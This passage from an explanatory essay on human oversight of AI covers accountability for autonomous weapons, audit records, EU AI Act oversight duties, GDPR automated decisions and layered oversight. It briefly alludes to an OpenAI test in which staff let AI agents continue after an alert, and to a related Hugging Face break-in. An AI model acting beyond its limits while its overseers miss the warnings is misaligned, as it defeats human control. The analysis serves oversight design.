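DiNapoli also assigns responsibility to different people depending on what went wrong. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, its designers and testers may be at fault. If it could never tell the two colours apart and the commander didn't know, perhaps those who trained its operators should answer for the death. DiNapoli concludes that meaningful control ensures accountability, but this goes too far. If the drone had passed every reasonable test for colour, its designers might have done nothing wrong, which would leave the responsibility gap Matthias describes.

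One factual disagreement is about what a machine can take into account. DiNapoli imagines an armed drone following enemy fighters through a city. It waits until they reach a quieter street, then fires lawfully and kills several civilians. If it had waited one more block, it could have hit only the fighters. He thinks a machine is poorly equipped for this kind of mercy and restraint. Santoro would presumably reply that engineers can write a rule to wait when a safer shot is likely soon. However, they can write that rule only if someone anticipates the need for it.

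DiNapoli and Santoro also differ in how much they expect from a person who approves individual attacks. DiNapoli thinks effective control is easiest to see here, as long as the person has real understanding and a real choice. Santoro doubts that the person can have either in the time available. Evidence from other fields mostly supports Santoro. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, though they were checking software and were in no danger themselves. Santoro's claim also covers only operators who are under extreme time pressure and know no more than the system does. Carnegie Council recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had 30 minutes to judge a warning of nuclear attack and correctly decided that it was a malfunction. Petrov had time to think and knew the system's weaknesses. Trials under realistic time pressure that compared errors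 with and without human approval could settle much of this disagreement.

No trial could settle Santoro and DiNapoli's disagreement about value. Santoro judges an arrangement by whether it strikes the right balance between errors, does so consistently and leaves clear lines of accountability. DiNapoli accepts that AI may become better than people at judging whether an attack is lawful, but he still wants people involved because he believes that someone on one side of a war must recognise the humanity of those on the other. If a machine killed half as many civilians as human soldiers would, Santoro would have a strong reason to prefer it, while DiNapoli would still find that recognition missing.

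This belief is hard to reconcile with DiNapoli's definition, which allows people to exercise control mainly through design and testing. An engineer who tested a drone two years ago has not recognised the humanity of the man it kills today. DiNapoli's example of control by design avoids this problem because it is a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. For weapons aimed at people, he would have to either require a person to be close to the decision or accept that recognition can happen in advance, when leaders decide how many harmless vans to risk hitting.

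### What a record must contain

Every reply to the responsibility gap depends on facts about the past, such as who chose a limit and what she knew. DiNapoli acknowledges that responsibility may be hard to determine in practice, and says any serious inquiry has to start from traceability and record-keeping. For the payment software, the record of a single limit could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
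|---|---|
| Limit | Invoices above £10,000 go to the clerk |
| Who set it | The finance director, on 2 March, from a draft by the vendor |
| Evidence | Last year's 96,000 invoices, in which most padded bills were above £10,000 |
| Known weakness | A supplier could split a bill |
| Who can suspend the software | The director, or the clerk on duty without asking her |
| Last review | 1 June: invoices between £9,000 and £10,000 had risen from 12 a month to 40, and the director kept the limit |

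The entry for 1 June matters most if split bills later cost the company £200,000. It shows that the director saw the warning and had the power to act on it. She may have had a good reason to wait, and the record should include it. Without this entry, she could say that nobody had noticed, and the clerk might get the blame.

The second row should also show who could have refused the draft. If the vendor would not let customers change the threshold, then the vendor set the limit, regardless of who signed the form.

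FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* lists similar requirements for government agencies, including audit trails, escalation procedures and designated officials with the power to override or suspend a system. That power also has to work in practice, which the company could test by asking the clerk to suspend the software one quiet afternoon and timing how long it takes. If she has to phone the vendor first, the record is wrong about her power to suspend it.

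The record should also include alerts and what people did about them. For OpenAI's test, the most useful entry would be the one for 27 June, listing which staff saw the alert, what information it contained and why they let the agents continue. People need to write these entries at the time, and the system must not be able to change them.

The tracing condition also requires that the person who signed the record understood the limits, which no record can prove. An auditor could test the director's understanding by showing her ten old invoices and asking her to say, without looking it up, what the software did with each.

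## What the law requires of human oversight

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the people who oversee certain AI systems to understand what those systems can and can't do. Two other rules affect whether people may govern from above the loop. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts automated decisions about people. Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons.

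### Which systems the AI Act covers

The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices, in which AI performs a safety function or is itself the product. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk even if a person takes part in its decisions. They also treat agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as a single system, so a company can't escape the rules by splitting the work among them.

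Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the finance director's software is probably outside these duties. The battery's trading controller probably is too. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, limits safety functions to preventing or reducing risks to people's health and safety or to property, and excludes software that only optimises performance. An insulin pump that uses AI to set doses would probably be covered as a medical device.

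Suppose a grid company uses an AI system that cuts off power to some districts within two seconds when the whole network is about to fail. This system protects people and property, so it is probably high-risk. A manager above the loop decides which districts the system may cut off and for how long, and she reads a report after each event.

### The five abilities of an overseer

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This wording helps the manager because it refers to the whole period of use rather than each action. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that overseers must have "as appropriate and proportionate".

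Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. The manager can study the limits before the system starts and follow its behaviour through logs and alarms. A monthly report alone would probably not be enough, because a fault could black out the same district several times before she read about it.

They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The manager could show this bias by too readily accepting settings that the provider's software drafted, though not in disconnections that nobody asks her to approve. Awareness is a modest requirement, since people can know about the bias and still show it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that systems include a "forced error" mode to test how far people trust them. The grid company could put a false figure in the manager's report and see whether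 she questions it.

The manager can interpret the system's output after the event if the system records what it sensed and which alternatives it rejected. AESIA recommends explanations that show what would have changed the outcome. For example, a record might show that the northern district would have kept its power if demand had been 3% lower.

It is much harder for the manager to have the next ability, which is to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Nobody can override a disconnection that takes two seconds. She can switch the system off before planned maintenance, and control-room staff can reconnect a district after a disconnection. She complies if any one of the listed powers is enough, but not if overseers must be able to change the outcome in every situation, because reconnecting a district after ten minutes can't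 undo the harm to someone whose breathing machine stopped. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, for instance with a stop button. The company can meet this requirement if someone on duty has the button and the network can fall back on a simpler protection system. Pressing the button prevents the next disconnection but doesn't prevent the current one. For an insulin pump, the "safe state" would have to last until the patient takes over. An automatic cut-off, like those that EU law requires for trading algorithms, could supplement the button but not replace it, because Article 14 requires that people be able to stop the system themselves.

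### How much oversight is enough

Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. AESIA accepts that intervening in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the stricter the checks and governance must be. The grid company would therefore need narrower limits and more testing than a company whose staff could veto each disconnection.

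AESIA's example shows how difficult this balance is. A faulty device sends wrong blood readings to an insulin system, which proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it without a doctor checking it. AESIA objects that this leaves medical control entirely to the AI. But no doctor could check the adjustments a pump makes every five minutes. Elsewhere in the guide, doctors receive information that lets them confirm the doses are having the right effect, which they can do from above the loop. The two passages are compatible if large proposed doses need someone's approval and small adjustments don't.

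Article 14 prohibits purely above-the-loop oversight of remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people by their faces from a distance. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a stadium may lawfully use cameras to spot banned fans. A turnstile that locked as soon as the software recognised a face would break the rule, however carefully the manager had set it up. If the software raises 200 alerts on a match day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking every alert twice takes three hours and twenty minutes of staff time.

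As with automated monitors, the second check adds little if the same photographs mislead both people. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have some of its most serious consequences.

### The deployer's duties

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. But a manager named on the chart lacks authority if they can't change the limits, and lacks support if they have only an hour a month to oversee 40 systems.

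Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions for a hiring system require a person to approve each rejection, the employer can't decide on its own to move its staff above the loop. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that a company that builds its own agent to sift job applications can become the provider. The company then has to design the oversight as well.

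A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. This minimum is too short for a board that reviews a system once a year, because half the year's logs could be deleted before the board meets.

### Start dates, guidance and standards

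The 2026 amendment postponed these duties but did not change the wording of Article 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Parliament and the Council moved the Annex III date from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

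A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An insulin pump first sold in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years under the old rules. AI in machinery will come under separate machinery rules, which must include corresponding requirements by August 2028.

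Providers and deployers still have little official guidance on what counts as enough oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission plans further guidelines on what high-risk systems must do. Neither set will be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law.

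Technical standards may matter more in practice. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A draft on human oversight, listed as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI drafts could skip the final vote if the public enquiry went well. They would then hold comments from the enquiry for the next version, so an objection to how a standard treats fast systems might not change the first edition.

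### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article protects individuals, so it would rarely apply to software that pays companies.

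Suppose a lender's software refuses 500 loan applications a day under rules that a credit director chose and reviews every month. She doesn't consider individual applicants, so the refusals are solely automated. The lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the applicant has explicitly consented.

When the lender relies on a contract or on consent, a refused applicant can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. If 4% of refused applicants do this and each case takes 20 minutes, the lender needs six hours and forty minutes of staff time a day, or roughly one full-time employee. Reviewing every refusal would take 25 employees. The lender can therefore govern most refusals from above, provided an exception applies and it has someone to handle the appeals. Applicants who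 don't know that they can appeal, or who assume the refusal was right, get no human review.

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve". Guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators endorsed in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, an Amsterdam appeal court found in April 2023 that the decisions counted as solely automated because Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part.

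The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. The bank could record how often its staff depart from the score and why, although they might rarely depart from it because it is good.

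In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR when planning AI oversight. The regulators' test of authority, competence and access to the facts is useful here and closely resembles Article 26 of the AI Act. But the two laws have different aims, and a system can meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still make a decision that the GDPR forbids.

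In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to let companies automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier to govern such decisions from above the loop.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 requires the US armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the United States told a United Nations meeting that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

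The directive doesn't require a person in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use, which would make no sense if a person had to approve every target.

People can instead exercise judgment when they decide where, when and against what to use a weapon. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. These requirements amount to limits, a fallback and an escalation rule. The directive also requires realistic testing, and commanders remain bound by the law of war.

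The directive does not require a human to approve each attack. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that it mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, which is true if involvement includes designing the weapon and authorising its use.

The wording described here dates from January 2023, when the department reissued the directive. Annett and Giordano still cited the directive as current policy in April 2026 and mentioned no revision. They also warned that as weapons become more autonomous, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, making it less clear who is responsible for the outcome.

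### Dividing oversight between people

A company can also comply by spreading authority among several people. No single person at the grid company could understand the model in depth, watch it around the clock and decide whether the company should use it at all. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is, but this vagueness also lets a company divide the job.

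*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs. People in the systemic layer look at results over days or weeks and change the system or the way others use it. People in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. In each layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass problems they can't solve to another layer.

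One example is an AI tool that checks brain scans for bleeding. A radiologist overrides the tool when it misreads a scan, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in its errors, and a governance committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients. These roles complement each other because the radiologist sees too few scans to notice a gradual decline in the tool's performance, and the committee meets too rarely to correct individual reports.

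The grid company could divide the five abilities in a similar way:

- The control-room engineer on duty can stop the system and reconnect districts.
- The manager and a specialist study the logs, interpret the disconnections and revise the limits.
- A safety committee decides in which situations the company may use the system, and checks that the others have the training and time they need.

This arrangement could meet duties that the manager could not meet alone. It probably fits Article 14, though a strict reading could require every designated overseer to have all five abilities. But if no one can override a disconnection within two seconds, adding more layers of oversight won't change that.

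The EU already expects providers of general-purpose AI models to divide responsibility for severe risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, describes how the code for these providers separates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code doesn't interpret Article 14, but it is a precedent for dividing the work as long as each part has a named owner and enough resources.

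The main danger is that overseers at each layer assume someone at another layer is watching. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four cases, including hiring and insulin delivery. In the hiring case, they found that two people could both officially be overseers without either taking responsibility. The exercise helped them find such gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether layered oversight reduces harm.

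In a hypothetical example, if three layers each catch half of all problems independently, only 12.5% get past all three. If each layer catches only 20% because it relies on the other two, about 51% get through, slightly more than the 50% that would get past a single layer catching half. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the leaders who handled the outage did not know what another OpenAI team had already seen.

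Clearer job descriptions help, but the grid company should also test them. It could plant a fault in the logs without telling the engineer, the manager or the committee, and record who notices it and whom they tell. If all three say afterwards that they thought it was somebody else's job, the company has found a gap in responsibility before a real fault occurs.

### How the rules apply to people above the loop

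| Rule | What it demands | Does governing from above satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: understanding, bias and interpretation | Overseers can learn the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret outputs | Yes, with good records and timely alarms |
| AI Act, Article 14: disregarding or reversing | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse an output | Unsettled, and most doubtful for fast, irreversible actions |
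| AI Act, Article 14: stopping | Overseers can intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Yes, if somebody on duty can stop it and the fallback is safe |
| AI Act, Article 14: biometric identification | Two people separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it | No, unless a legal exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers follow the instructions and assign competent, trained overseers with authority and support | Yes, if the instructions allow it and the overseers can change or suspend the system |
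| GDPR, Article 22: general rule | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No, unless one of the three exceptions applies |
| GDPR, Article 22: contract and consent exceptions | People can obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Only if staff with real authority handle appeals |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | It can, but what is appropriate depends on the weapon and its use |
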